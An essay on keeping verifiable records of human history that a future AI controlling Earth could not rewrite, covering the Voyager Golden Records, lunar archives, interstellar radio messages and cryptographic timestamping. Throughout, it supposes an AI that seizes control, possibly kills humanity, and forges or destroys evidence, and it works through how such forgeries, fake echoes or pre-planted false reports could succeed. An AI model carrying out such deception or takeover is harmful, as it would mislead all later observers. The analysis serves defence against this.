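The records furthest from Earth are on Voyager 1 and 2, which NASA launched in 1977. Each carries a Golden Record, a gold-plated copper disc 30 centimetres wide with sounds and pictures for anyone who might find it. Its makers left out war, which limits how far an observer should trust it as a portrait of humanity.

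An aluminium cover protects the disc, and NASA's *The Golden Record Cover* explains the diagrams on it. They show where to put the stylus, how fast to turn the disc, and how to build pictures of 512 lines each from the signal. A finder might not know what a second is, so the designers drew a hydrogen atom and took their unit of time, 0.70 billionths of a second, from a change of state in it. The cover uses this unit to give the time for one turn of the disc, which is 3.6 seconds. The first picture is a circle, so a finder who gets an oval knows that the proportions are wrong.

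The cover dates the launch in two ways. One is a map that shows the Sun's position relative to 14 pulsars, stars that flash at very regular intervals, and gives the interval for each. Pulsars gradually slow down, so the intervals indicate when the designers drew the map. A later forger could also calculate these intervals, as with the diagram of the sky for the New Mexico waste site.

The other clock is a spot of very pure uranium-238, two centimetres across. Uranium-238 slowly turns into other elements, and half of any sample decays in about 4.5 billion years. Heat, cold and chemistry make practically no difference to the rate. A finder can therefore count the atoms that have decayed (D) and the uranium-238 atoms that remain (U), and calculate the age:

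age = (half-life ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + D/U)

If about one uranium atom has decayed for every 6,400 that remain, the spot is a million years old. The finder can measure the half-life independently with uranium from anywhere, and needs no signature, calendar or witness to date the spot. This is an advance on the Westinghouse capsule, whose packing list depends on the word of three officials. The finder has to trust only that the uranium was pure at the start.

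A capable forger would exploit the assumption that the uranium started out free of decay products. Suppose that in 2130 an AI makes a false Golden Record and wants it to look as if it dates from 1977. It has to add the decay products of about 150 years. In a sample that young, nearly all the decayed atoms are still uranium-234, so the AI would mix in roughly one atom of uranium-234 for every 40 million of uranium-238. Imitating a million years of decay would be more work, because uranium-238 passes through a chain of elements on its way to lead. The forger would have to get the amount of every long-lived member of the chain right, along with the helium that the decays leave in the metal. But the proportions are a textbook calculation, and an AI with a good nuclear laboratory could probably manage it.

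A forger could skip faking the age of the uranium on the Voyager record's cover if the record were found late enough. NASA's page on the cover gives the uranium's half-life as 4.51 billion years, while NASA's account of how the record was made gives 4.468 billion. This difference of about 1% would change the estimated age of a million-year-old record by about 9,000 years. Better measurements would narrow the gap, but a finder a million years from now would need to be accurate to one part in ten thousand to tell a record made in 1977 from one made in 2077. That finder could use the uranium to prove that the record was very old, but probably not that it was older than the AI. Someone who found the record after only a few centuries would be better placed, because a hundred years would be a large fraction of its age, although they would have to detect one decayed atom among tens of millions.

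The disc should last long enough for any of these observers. Timothy Ferris, who produced it, expects it to last at least a billion years, according to the Long Now Foundation. Nick Oberg presented a study of the probes' future at an astronomy meeting in 2021. According to TheSpaceWriter's *Messaging the Cosmos* (2021), he said the records could survive, but not with certainty, since the probes may pass through clouds of gas and dust. *Interstellar communication. VII* supports the more optimistic view, estimating that erosion between the stars is about a millionth of the rate in the solar system and would remove around 0.02 microns in a billion years.

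### Catching up with Voyager

The Golden Records seem better protected than anything on the Moon because they are so far away. Voyager 1 is about 26 billion kilometres (one light-day) from Earth and is moving away at about 17 kilometres a second. No spacecraft flying today could overtake it soon.

A better spacecraft could catch Voyager 1. Suppose an AI launches a probe after it a century from now, at 1% of the speed of light. Voyager 1 will then be about three light-days away, up from about one today. The probe covers a light-day in 100 days, so it would catch up in a little over 300 days, including about two days to make up for Voyager's motion during the chase.

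No probe launched so far has come close to 1% of light speed, but engineers have studied much faster designs. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) examines a probe weighing about a gram that would reach 20% of light speed within minutes of launch. The table gives the length of the chase at both speeds, ignoring the time the pursuer takes to accelerate.

| Years before the pursuer leaves | Distance to Voyager 1 at that time | Chase at 1% of light speed | Chase at 20% of light speed |
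|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 light-days | 10 months | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 22 light-days | 6 years | 3.6 months |
| 10,000 | 208 light-days | 57 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 57 light-years | 5,700 years | 280 years |

Voyager will never be far enough away to be safe from interception, because each century of head start adds only about seven months to the time the slower of the pursuing spacecraft would need to catch it. Only a radio signal would keep its lead, because it travels at the speed of light.

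The AI would still have to find the probe. Voyager 1 will have stopped transmitting long before then, and an error of one millimetre per second in its measured speed would put it about 3,000 kilometres from its predicted position after a century. That is a small region by the standards of space, but a pursuer travelling at 3,000 kilometres a second would have only about a second to search it. Hitting the probe would destroy the record, but altering the record would be much harder, because the pursuer would first have to slow down to Voyager's speed, which takes about as much effort as speeding up. The AI would also need a second pursuit to reach Voyager 2, which is travelling in another direction.

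An AI that wanted to rewrite history might reasonably decide not to pursue the Golden Records on the two Voyager probes. Neither probe will pass very close to a star, and alien visitors would have even less idea than the AI where to look. The records are hard to destroy mainly because they are small and lost in space, which also makes it unlikely that anyone will ever use them to correct a false history.

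### How soon an AI could get to the Moon

The nickel libraries are safe from an AI as long as it can only rewrite connected computers. But computers on Earth control the machines that could reach the libraries, and there will soon be more of those machines. Foust reports that NASA is aiming for ten robotic landings in 2028. Jspace News describes a nuclear-powered rover called PROMISE, due to launch late that year, which will drill about a metre into the ground near the south pole. Turchin and Denkenberger recommended that region for a long-lived archive and thought it would need to be buried at least a metre deep. An AI that took over such a rover could damage an archive within driving distance, but it would need luck to find one there, and the existing libraries are scattered over the Moon.

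An AI with factories and launch sites could send a lander to each library, since their locations are public, and remove or replace the discs. *Nanofiche* publishes the manufacturing method along with the patent numbers. The foundation also adds an optical security mark to every page, but an AI that could build the same equipment could presumably copy the mark. A reasonable guess is that this would take a few years, depending on how quickly the AI could build rockets. Even if nickel lasts 50 million years, or 5 billion, visitors who arrived centuries later could not assume that the discs were the originals.

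The archives would be most useful if an AI broke down before it could reach them. Suppose an AI rewrote every database on Earth and wiped out most or all of humanity, but broke down before it had built any spacecraft. Its false account might survive in the ruins, but the libraries on the Moon would be untouched. Any human survivors or their descendants could compare the two once they had spaceflight again. A species that evolved 100 million years later would need an archive several metres below the Moon's surface, and nobody has buried one there yet.

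## Messages sent to other stars

A radio or laser message to another star travels at the speed of light, so nothing can overtake it. This makes it the only kind of record that nobody can recall or edit once it has been sent, since an AI could chase down even the Voyager probes.

### A lead that never shrinks

Suppose people send a message D years before an AI takes control. By the time of the takeover, the message is D light-years away, and nothing the AI sends in the same direction can catch up with it. A listener on that path therefore receives the message at least D years before anything from the AI, including noise meant to drown it out.

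According to Alexander Zaitsev's *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, a radar dish at Yevpatoria in Crimea sent messages to five stars in July 2003, the nearest of them 32.8 light-years away. The message to that star will arrive in 2036. If an AI seized control in mid-2030, as in *AI 2027*, a message it sent then would arrive in 2063, so a listener there would have had only the human account for 27 years. A probe launched then at 20% of light speed would arrive in about 2194.

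A listener who knows the distance to Earth can also work out when a signal was sent by subtracting the travel time from the arrival time. Astronomers can measure distances to nearby stars well enough to get this date right to within a few weeks. An AI can't backdate a signal, because nothing it sends after 2030 can arrive as early as a signal sent in 2003. Carrying a transmitter part of the way would not help, since the transmitter would have to travel more slowly than light. The arrival time is therefore much better evidence that a record predates the AI than the uranium on the Golden Record is. But anyone who comes after the signal has passed has to trust the listener's record of when it arrived.

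### The messages so far

People have sent only a few messages containing much information. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent the first in 1974, at a ceremony for the telescope's upgrade. In a recording played in Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message*, the astronomer Frank Drake tells the guests that by the time the transmission ends, its first words will be three quarters of the way to the orbit of Mars. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) describes the message as more a demonstration of technology than a real attempt to communicate, since a reply would take some 50,000 years.

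Zaitsev directed the next three messages in the table, all from Yevpatoria. The powers are averages over the whole transmission.

| Message | Sent | Destination | Size | Power and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | November 1974 | Star cluster M13, about 22,000 light-years away | 1,679 bits | 450 kilowatts for 3 minutes |
| Cosmic Call 1 | May to July 1999 | 4 stars, 52 to 71 light-years away | 370,967 bits | 150 kilowatts for 16 hours |
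| Teen Age Message | August and September 2001 | 6 stars, 46 to 69 light-years away | 648,220 bits, plus music | 100 kilowatts for 6 hours |
| Cosmic Call 2 | July 2003 | 5 stars, 33 to 46 light-years away | Included parts of the earlier three | 150 kilowatts for 15 hours |
| Beacon in the Galaxy | Not sent | Stars about 13,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre | About 204,000 bits | No transmitter yet |

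(The distance to M13 follows *Colloquium* (2026), a review of Arecibo's astronomy. Older accounts usually give 24,000 or 25,000 light-years.)

Zaitsev counts only four real messages up to 2003, but he leaves out one that two Japanese astronomers sent to the star Altair in 1983 to mark a comics magazine's fifteenth anniversary. *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (Williams, 2026) describes its thirteen pictures, which included a series on evolution from primitive life to a human family, and its closing toast, which came with the formula for alcohol. Altair is 16.7 light-years away, so the message arrived in 2000.

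Later transmissions were mostly art or publicity. In 2008 a Beatles song went to the star Polaris and a Doritos advertisement went to another star system. Science lessons and music will reach Luyten's Star, 12 light-years away, in 2030 and 2031. In May 2025 the European Space Agency beamed Strauss's *Blue Danube* waltz toward Voyager 1. A successor to the 1974 message has been written but not sent. *The Last Arecibo Message* (Palencia-Torres, Quiñones-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) presents the text, which came out of a competition at the observatory, whose telescope collapsed in December 2020.

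*A Beacon in the Galaxy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a message to be sent from two telescopes, FAST in China and the Allen Telescope Array in California. Both can only receive, so they would need transmitters before they could send it.

### What a few thousand bits can convey

The Arecibo message is 1,679 bits long, enough for about 35 words of English. Its designers used the bits for a picture 23 dots wide and 73 high. *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975) lists the picture's contents: a way of counting, five chemical elements, the building blocks and double helix of DNA, a human figure with its height, the planets, the human population, and the telescope with its diameter.

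The population figure is the useful item for an observer checking a cover story. The message puts it at about 4.3 billion, though the true figure in 1974 was closer to 4 billion. An AI could not persuade an observer who had read the message that humans were a few scattered bands in 1974. The telescope shows that humans were good engineers, but nothing in the picture indicates whether they were violent. The message also describes DNA, but an AI would have little reason to lie about that.

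Longer messages could have covered more of this, but their designers mostly chose mathematics and science. Jiang and colleagues considered a timeline of human history and dropped it because each event would need a picture of at least 128 by 128 dots, or 16,384 bits. A dozen such pictures would fill the whole message. They also left out human culture and language, partly because they doubted that humans would understand such images from another civilization. They kept the population and a timestamp that counts the years since the Big Bang. Cosmologists know the age of the universe only to within about 20 million years, so the timestamp would be much less exact than the date the listener could work out from the travel time.

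A message made for checking history would contain a lot of ordinary text. Zaitsev calculates that the planetary radar at Goldstone in California could send 550 bits a second to a listener 70 light-years away with a square kilometre of antenna. At that rate, a gigabyte, enough for roughly a thousand books, would take five and a half months of continuous transmission. Nobody has tried anything on this scale. Longer and more complex messages are also likely to be harder to decipher.

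### How large a dish the listener needs

A signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance:

S = W ÷ (4πR²)

Here S is the power arriving on each square metre, R is the distance, and W is the transmitter's effective power, which is its actual power multiplied by how strongly the dish concentrates it. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, calculated W for Cosmic Call 1. The dish concentrated 150 kilowatts about 7 million times in one direction, which makes W about 10<sup>12</sup> watts, but almost all of the rest of the sky received nothing.

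Whether a listener can read the message depends on how S compares with the noise in the receiver. The noise power is kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the receiver's temperature and B is the range of frequencies it has to let in, which is about equal to the number of bits per second. Billingham and Benford ask for a signal ten times as strong as the noise. The collecting area A that a listener needs is then

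A = 10 × kTB × 4πR² ÷ W

To read the slow part of Cosmic Call 1, sent at 100 bits a second, a listener 70 light-years away with a very good receiver at 20 degrees above absolute zero would need a collecting area of about 1.5 million square metres. That is a perfect dish 1.4 kilometres across, with around twenty times the area FAST uses at any one time. The Arecibo transmitter had about ten times the effective power and sent only 10 bits a second, but its target, M13, is so far away that reading the message there would take a dish about 44 kilometres across.

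Billingham and Benford estimate that a dish like the one at Yevpatoria could read the slow part of Cosmic Call 1 only up to 3 light-years away, which is closer than the nearest star. They put the limit at 19 light-years for the Square Kilometre Array, a giant telescope under construction in Australia and South Africa. The fast part, sent at 2,000 bits a second, could be read over less than a quarter of those distances.

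Zaitsev expects Yevpatoria to deliver 60 bits a second across 70 light-years. This conflicts with Billingham and Benford's result because the two calculations assume different receivers. Zaitsev assumes a full square kilometre of antenna, while Billingham and Benford use the much lower sensitivity that prototype dishes had achieved. With the same telescope, the calculations agree almost exactly, but nobody knows how well equipped the aliens are.

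A listener with a smaller telescope could still detect the message. By adding up the signal over four hours, a Yevpatoria-sized dish could detect it from 108 light-years away, and a Square Kilometre Array from 648 light-years away. But adding up the signal merges the ones and zeros, so the content is lost. The listener would learn that somebody near the Sun had a powerful transmitter in 1999. That would contradict an AI's claim to have found the planet empty, but few other false claims about the past.

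Even a listener with a big enough dish would have to point it at the Sun at the right time, guess the bit rate and work out how the signal encodes its bits. A stronger transmitter would make the signal easier to receive. Billingham and Benford estimated that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light-years would cost $1.2 billion in 2011 prices if it sent short pulses, or $6.8 billion if it transmitted continuously. A government or a large technology company could afford either.

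### After the message arrives

The Arecibo message was sent once and lasted less than three minutes. If nobody in M13 is listening when it arrives, some 22,000 years from now, it will have no effect there. One of the referees of *A Beacon in the Galaxy* asked how far away its signal could be detected and how often it would be repeated. Both questions matter for a historical record too. Repeating a message for years gives listeners many more chances to receive it, but the repetitions have to stop, or they become untrustworthy, once an advanced AI controls the transmitter.

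A listener who records the message has to keep it, perhaps for centuries, until there is a reason to compare it with another account. Meanwhile, the AI can send its own version. It could build a transmitter a million times as powerful as the one at Yevpatoria, which would let a listener 70 light-years away read its message with a dish 1.4 metres across. Although the human message would have arrived earlier, the AI's might be the first that anyone there could read.

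The AI might be able to mislead the listener without contradicting the humans, by continuing their series of messages in the same style and reporting that all was well on Earth. The listener would know when each message had been sent but not who had sent it. The AI could also try to discredit the early messages by pointing to their mistakes. The Arecibo message, for instance, gives the human genome as about 4.3 billion base pairs, when the real number is about 3.2 billion. Or the AI could travel to the listener and destroy the recording, or offer so much better evidence of its own that the recording no longer seemed important.

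Nobody on Earth can use a message once it has been sent to another star. Survivors and any new species would have to hear about it from whoever received it.

### Sending a hash instead of a history

A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long and would take less than three seconds to send at the speed of the slow part of Cosmic Call 1. The sender could spread it over four hours, giving each bit nearly a minute. According to Billingham and Benford's formula, the distance at which a listener can read a message grows with the square root of the time spent on each bit, so the slower transmission could be read 75 times farther away. A listener with a dish like Yevpatoria's could then read the hash from more than 200 light-years away, provided that both sides could keep their frequencies extremely steady. With the same transmitter, a message ten times as long would take 40 hours to send if it were to be readable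 at the same distance.

On its own, however, a hash looks like 256 random bits. The sender would have to explain that it is a hash and how to calculate one, which would probably take thousands more bits. The hash is also useless unless the files survive somewhere else.

If the files survive, the listener could use the hash to check whatever a visiting AI presented as the complete newspapers of 2026. An honest AI could pass this test easily, but a dishonest one would probably say that the originals had burned in the war, and the listener could not disprove this.

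### Listening for an echo

A commenter on an online forum proposed that people on Earth could use a signal's light-speed head start themselves by aiming a laser carrying the data at a star 50 light-years away and waiting a century for the faint reflection from its planets. The commenter expected future technology to be able to read the reflection and thought no AI on Earth could forge it.

The echo has to spread out twice, once on the way there and again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. The same formula gives a rough estimate:

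received power = W ÷ (4πR²) × σ ÷ (4πR²) × A

Here σ is the reflecting area at the far end. A generous assumption is a planet the size of Jupiter that reflects everything that hits it. A radio signal from Yevpatoria would deliver about five billionths of a watt to the entire planet, and a square kilometre of antenna on Earth would collect about one photon of the reflection every 50 million years.

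A laser does better because its beam is much narrower. A one-megawatt infrared laser shining through a ten-metre telescope would put about 5 watts on the planet, if the senders could aim well enough to hit it. A square kilometre of telescope mirrors on Earth would then catch about one photon every 3,000 years. The laser would need about 5 terawatts, roughly a quarter of the power humanity uses, to get back even the 1,679 bits of the Arecibo message within a year at one photon per bit. These figures ignore the star's own light, which would swamp the echo. A dusty star system would reflect more, but the dust lies at many distances, so the echo of each bit would spread over hours and blur into the next ones.

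The echo is also easier to forge than the commenter thought. An AI with spacecraft could put a transmitter a light-day from Earth, in the direction of the star, and send a false echo timed to arrive when people expected the real one. The false echo would be much stronger than the real one. Only an AI confined to the Earth's surface could not do this, and even that AI might control the telescope used to receive the echo.

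### Could messages endanger Earth?

Some astronomers think people should not send messages. Soon after the Arecibo transmission, the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle proposed a ban. Billingham and Benford repeat Stephen Hawking's comparison of humanity after contact to the peoples of the Caribbean after Columbus arrived. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so any civilization that receives a message is probably much older and may be much more powerful. Nobody can know its intentions.

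Critics of sending messages to other stars want a moratorium until there is an international consensus. They also argue that the existing rules are inconsistent. Principles adopted by the International Academy of Astronautics in 1989 ask people to consult internationally before replying to a detected signal. The critics say that if people should consult before answering a civilization they have heard from, they should certainly consult before sending a message to one they know nothing about.

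A second objection, made in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), is that the senders speak for humanity without the consent of most humans, and can't take responsibility for consequences that may come hundreds or thousands of years later. The same review finds that no policy currently limits such transmissions. In 1995 the academy drafted a declaration on sending messages, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025). It updated its main declaration this year, as *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) notes, but that one covers how to conduct the search for other civilizations.

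Zaitsev replies that it is too late to hide, because American and Soviet missile-warning radars have been transmitting day and night since the 1960s, and a dangerous civilization has either found the Earth already or soon will. Communications with spacecraft could also reveal the Earth. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports that an observer in line with Earth and Mars would have been inside one of NASA's beams to Mars 77% of the time from 2005 through 2024. Zaitsev also argues that if every civilization only listens, nobody will ever hear anything. Russian scientists at a 2005 conference agreed that sending messages was necessary as well as searching for them, according to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019).

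The reply about radar is fairly strong against objections to the messages sent so far, which are faint and went to a handful of stars. It is a weaker defence of a message that would work as a historical record. Such a message would have to be bright enough to read and repeated for a long time, so it could reveal the Earth to listeners who would have missed the radars. Billingham and Benford doubt that anyone with a realistic receiver could read the Earth's past leakage as messages.

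Jiang and colleagues are more optimistic about the listeners. They think that a species able to communicate across space has probably learned to cooperate and has survived the period when it could have destroyed itself. This is a guess, and it is not very reassuring, because humans have often cooperated in order to conquer other humans. Jiang and colleagues add that the fear of mutual destruction would keep the peace, but this would be true only if humans could threaten the other side.

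A message sent to other stars as insurance against an AI rewriting history could attract hostile visitors, but how much that matters depends on what has happened to humans by the time they arrive. If an AI has already killed everyone, the visitors can't harm humans further, and the message may be the only honest account the visitors have. If humans have survived and kept control of their own history, they will have taken the risk for a record they didn't need. The archives in the salt mine and on the Moon carry much less of this risk, because visitors would have to reach the Earth or the Moon before finding them.

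## Proving that a file existed before a given date

A cryptographic timestamp lets anyone with a copy of a file check that exactly this file existed by a certain date. If that date is before an AI existed, the AI did not write the file. The check works even if the file was never hidden or moved off a server that the AI controls, although the AI can delete the file there.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telephone laboratory Bellcore, published two schemes for proving when a file existed. They wanted to stop people from misdating computer files, which, unlike paper, do not show erasures or yellow with age. In one scheme, a service links each document's hash to the hashes that came before it, so nobody can later insert a new document into the sequence. In the other, the document's hash determines which other users must date and sign it, so the person submitting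 it cannot choose the witnesses.

According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta's *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), someone who wants to prove that a document was made before a certain moment has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe, for example by printing the document's hash in a newspaper. Proving that it was made after a certain moment instead requires including something nobody could have predicted, as a kidnapper does by photographing a hostage with that day's newspaper.

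A pre-AI record needs only proof that it existed before a given date, because a later forger would be trying to make new work look old. The same proof also works against an AI that presents old material as new. If an AI presented genuine footage of the Second World War as footage of a war in 2030, a 2017 timestamp on the original film would show that the footage predates that war.

### One hash for many files

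Publishing every file's hash separately would be expensive. Bayer and colleagues therefore combined many hashes into one, using a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had devised for a directory of encryption keys. People now call it a Merkle tree. A library with eight files would build one like this:

1. It computes the hash of each file, giving H1 to H8.
2. It joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result, giving H12. It does the same with the other pairs, giving H34, H56 and H78.
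3. It joins and hashes these in pairs, giving H1234 and H5678, and then joins and hashes those two. The last hash is the root.
4. It publishes the root on a known date, in a place where nobody can change it.
5. For each file, it keeps the few hashes that link the file to the root. For file 3, these are H4, H12 and H5678, with a note of which side each one goes on.

An observer who receives file 3 and its three hashes computes H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, then combines that with H12 and the result with H5678. If the final hash matches the published root, the file is the one the library had. Changing a single comma in the file would change H3 and every hash above it. The observer doesn't need the other seven files.

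Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each path, so each path for N files has about log<sub>2</sub> N hashes. Bayer and colleagues compare the method to a tournament in which the organisers publicise only the winner, while each player remembers a short list of opponents.

In 2016, Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, launched OpenTimestamps, a free service that uses this method with Bitcoin's public ledger as the anchor. The software includes an example proof for a file containing the words "Hello World!". The proof is a list of instructions to add certain characters before or after the previous result and hash again. Anyone who follows them arrives at a value in the ledger from May 28, 2015. Todd explains that people do not have to trust the service, because the worst it can do is go offline.

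### The Internet Archive's 750 million files

In 2017, Todd combined the hashes of 750 million Internet Archive files in one tree and put the root in a single Bitcoin transaction, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. A tree of that size has 30 levels, so the path for each file has about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 960 bytes, or about half a page of typing. Roughly a dozen more hashes connect the root to Bitcoin's ledger.

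The magazine's headline exaggerates. The tree covered books, films, songs, software and documents, but not the webpages saved by the Archive's Wayback Machine, according to Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology*. Those pages may be the most useful part of the Archive for checking a story about the recent past. In Todd's own example of why dates matter, a saved webpage helped show that Craig Wright, an Australian who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, had backdated a key he offered as proof.

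Archived webpages are difficult to timestamp because the archive rebuilds a page each time someone opens it, adding a banner and rewriting the links, which can change the page's hash. For *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages* (2018), Nelson, Weigle and colleagues loaded each of 16,627 saved pages from 17 archives 35 times over eleven months. Seven out of eight pages produced more than one hash, and one in six produced a different hash every time. One saved page from the US Fish and Wildlife Service showed an eagle on the first visit, a tiger on the second and a mountain on the third.

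An archive can avoid this problem by hashing the files it stores instead of the page it displays. But visitors usually can't get those files, and one page may draw on hundreds of them. An observer who checked only displayed pages would get so many false alarms that an AI could easily pass off a deliberate change as another glitch.

OpenTimestamps offered a public search page for looking up the proof of any of the 750 million files. In about 2024, verpcr, a user of the social network Mastodon, pointed out that the page had been down for more than five years. Todd replied that he had made no progress with the Internet Archive, and that he understood some people there wanted nothing to do with Bitcoin or, probably, with him. His general service still runs, and OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* still lists four free servers.

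The 2017 root is still in Bitcoin's ledger, but it is useless to someone who has a file but not its path. Rebuilding the paths would require the full list of 750 million hashes in the original order. At 32 bytes per hash, the list would take up 24 gigabytes. That would fit on a phone, so thousands of people could easily keep copies.

### Old files and old forgers

Nobody knows whether forgery or detection will be ahead in fifty years. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Svensson argued that timestamps make this uncertainty matter much less. Without a timestamp, a photograph could have been forged at any time up to the day someone examines it. If it was timestamped in 2017, any forgery must have been made by then, and the examiner can use every detection method invented since.

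Proof that files existed before a given date helps a lot in detecting a cover story. An AI in control of the Earth could probably fabricate a flawless newspaper from 2017. But if the files provably existed in 2017, an observer only has to ask whether anyone could have forged them by then, and nobody in 2017 could have forged millions of books and films that agreed with one another.

The later a photograph is timestamped, the weaker the evidence that it was not AI-generated. Someone who finds a photograph timestamped in December 2026 has to consider whether image generators could have made it by then. The timestamp would still show that the photograph was not fabricated decades later to support a cover story.

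Some people want to set aside material from before AI-generated text became common, much as physicists used to look for steel made before the first nuclear tests because later steel was slightly radioactive. In *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping*, Johnson describes timestamping an online journal before the release of GPT-4 so that future readers could be sure a human wrote it. The timestamp doesn't quite prove this, since GPT-3 could already write passable short articles. A commenter on Svensson's post suggested also using such text to train AI systems, because earlier AI systems had not influenced it. GitHub's Arctic snapshot of February 2020 is a much larger collection from before AI-written code was common, though GitHub made it for other reasons.

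Svensson proposed timestamping all public content, starting with the Internet Archive, and estimated the cost. Storing 64 bytes of hashes for each of 780 billion items would take about 50 terabytes, or a few hundred dollars' worth of hard disks. Labour, backups and serving proofs brought the estimate to between $10,000 and $100,000 a year.

Commenters thought this budget was much too low. One said the project would need at least one full-time engineer, at $130,000 to $250,000 a year. Another pointed out that someone would have to read more than 100 petabytes of data to compute the hashes. Svensson conceded the budget was probably wrong.

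Hashing the data would take fairly little computing. A hundred processor cores, each hashing a gigabyte a second, could process 100 petabytes in less than two weeks. But an outsider would need about two and a half years to download the data at ten gigabits a second, so the Internet Archive would realistically have to do the hashing itself, and so far it has not wanted to.

Some commenters also doubted that the timestamps would add much, because it would be very surprising if the Internet Archive backdated anything. That is reasonable if the worry is about the Archive's present staff, but it doesn't address the risk that an AI could take over the Archive's computers and backdate files.

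A more serious objection is that files change for innocent reasons. If an image-hosting company recompresses its pictures to save space, every picture gets a new hash and the old timestamps no longer match. Svensson replied that people could prove the date of the old version and then argue that the difference doesn't matter. This works only if someone has kept the old version. So a record made for this purpose should be in a format that nobody will ever need to convert, such as plain text.

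### What the date leaves open

A timestamp does not show whether a file's contents are true. Todd imagines a colleague who denies writing something in an online chat a year ago. A timestamped log would not prove that the colleague wrote it, because someone who foresaw the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting logs. He also points out that if he had known in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming, he could have produced fake founding documents with genuine timestamps.

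An AI that expected to take control one day could also write false reports of human atrocities while people still ran the world, and timestamp them with everything else. It would have to guess years ahead which lies it would need, and its reports would sit in the same collections as honest ones that contradicted them. But the observer could not use the dates to tell the false reports from the honest ones.

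The proven date may also be much later than the document. If someone timestamps a 1987 newspaper in 2026, the timestamp proves only that the newspaper existed by 2026. Svensson suggests that an archive could digitally sign a statement that the newspaper dates from 1987, and then timestamp the signed statement. The observer would know that the archive made the statement before the AI could have forged it. If someone later stole or broke the archive's signing key, the statement would still be good evidence, because the timestamp would show that it was signed before then.

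The observer also needs to know when the AI became capable of interfering. Todd compares timestamps to the records on a hacked server. Auditors can trust every record timestamped before the break-in, but only if they know when the break-in happened.

Finally, a timestamp cannot bring a file back if an AI has deleted every copy.

### Noticing that a file is missing

A Merkle tree can reveal a deletion if some of the files survive. Suppose an AI shows an observer all of the library's eight files except file 4. To prove that file 3 is genuine, the AI has to supply H4, because the observer can't calculate the published root without it. The observer can then ask what H4 is the hash of. If the AI hides files 3 and 4 together, it still has to supply H34 to prove that file 1 is genuine.

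The observer cannot read the missing file, because nobody can recover a file's contents from its hash. But if a possible copy turns up later, perhaps in a buried archive, the observer can hash it and check whether it is the file the AI left out.

Slovenia once erased people from its registry of residents. If Slovenia had published a root hash of the registry beforehand and given out the full list of hashes, auditors could have counted the missing entries without learning anyone's name. A resident who had kept a copy of an entry and its path could have proved that the entry was once in the registry.

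An AI could explain the gap by claiming that file 4 burned in the war, or that H4 never belonged to a real file. The second excuse is plausible because tree builders sometimes add random filler. For private collections, Svensson recommends pairing each file's hash with a random value, so that the proof for one file does not reveal that another exists. A librarian could make the excuse harder to use by adding a catalogue to the tree, with the title, date and hash of every file. The observer would then know that the missing item was, say, the newspaper of March 4, 2026.

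A hash tree doesn't show what its builders left out. If the library collected only cheerful newspapers, all the hashes would match, but the observer would still get a misleading picture.

### If the hash function weakens

Besides second preimages, cryptographers worry about collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. An attacker looking for a collision can choose both files, while in a second preimage attack one file is fixed in advance.

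Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday, while it takes about 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. With SHA-256, an attacker who can only guess needs around 2<sup>128</sup> tries to find a collision and 2<sup>256</sup> to find a second preimage.

A dishonest contributor could exploit a collision by preparing a true report and a false one with the same hash, submitting the true one for timestamping, and bringing out the false one years later. An AI that appears after the timestamping can't do this, because the genuine file's hash is already fixed. It would need a second preimage, which is a different file with that same hash, and that file would also have to read like a believable newspaper.

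The three best-known hash functions differ mainly in how well they resist collisions.

| Function | Length of hash | Collisions | Second preimages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | First found in 2004, now take seconds | Attacks exist only in theory |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | First found in 2017 | No practical attack known |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | None found | No practical attack known |

MD5 dates from the early 1990s. People have been able to find collisions in it for two decades, but nobody has published a practical way to find second preimages. Johnson's journal relies on SHA-1, which its software still used when Johnson made the timestamp. Johnson accepted SHA-1 for the same reason, judging that collisions alone would not help a later forger.

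SHA-256 scrambles each block of a file in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure their progress in breaking it by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the record for practical collisions from 31 steps to 35. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then brought 36 steps within practical reach and described an attack on 38 steps that would take about 2<sup>104</sup> operations, too many for any existing computer.

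The attacks useful to a later forger cover more steps of the hash function but save much less work. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical way to find a file that matches a given hash for up to 47 steps. The previous record was 45 steps, with an attack only about 1.4 times as fast as guessing.

A large tree makes forgery somewhat easier, because a forged file can match any of its hashes. An AI trying to pass off a forged file as part of the 2017 collection would have 750 million hashes to match, so each try would be 750 million times as likely to succeed as it would against a single hash. At the speed of the whole Bitcoin network in 2015, finding a match would still take around 10<sup>43</sup> years.

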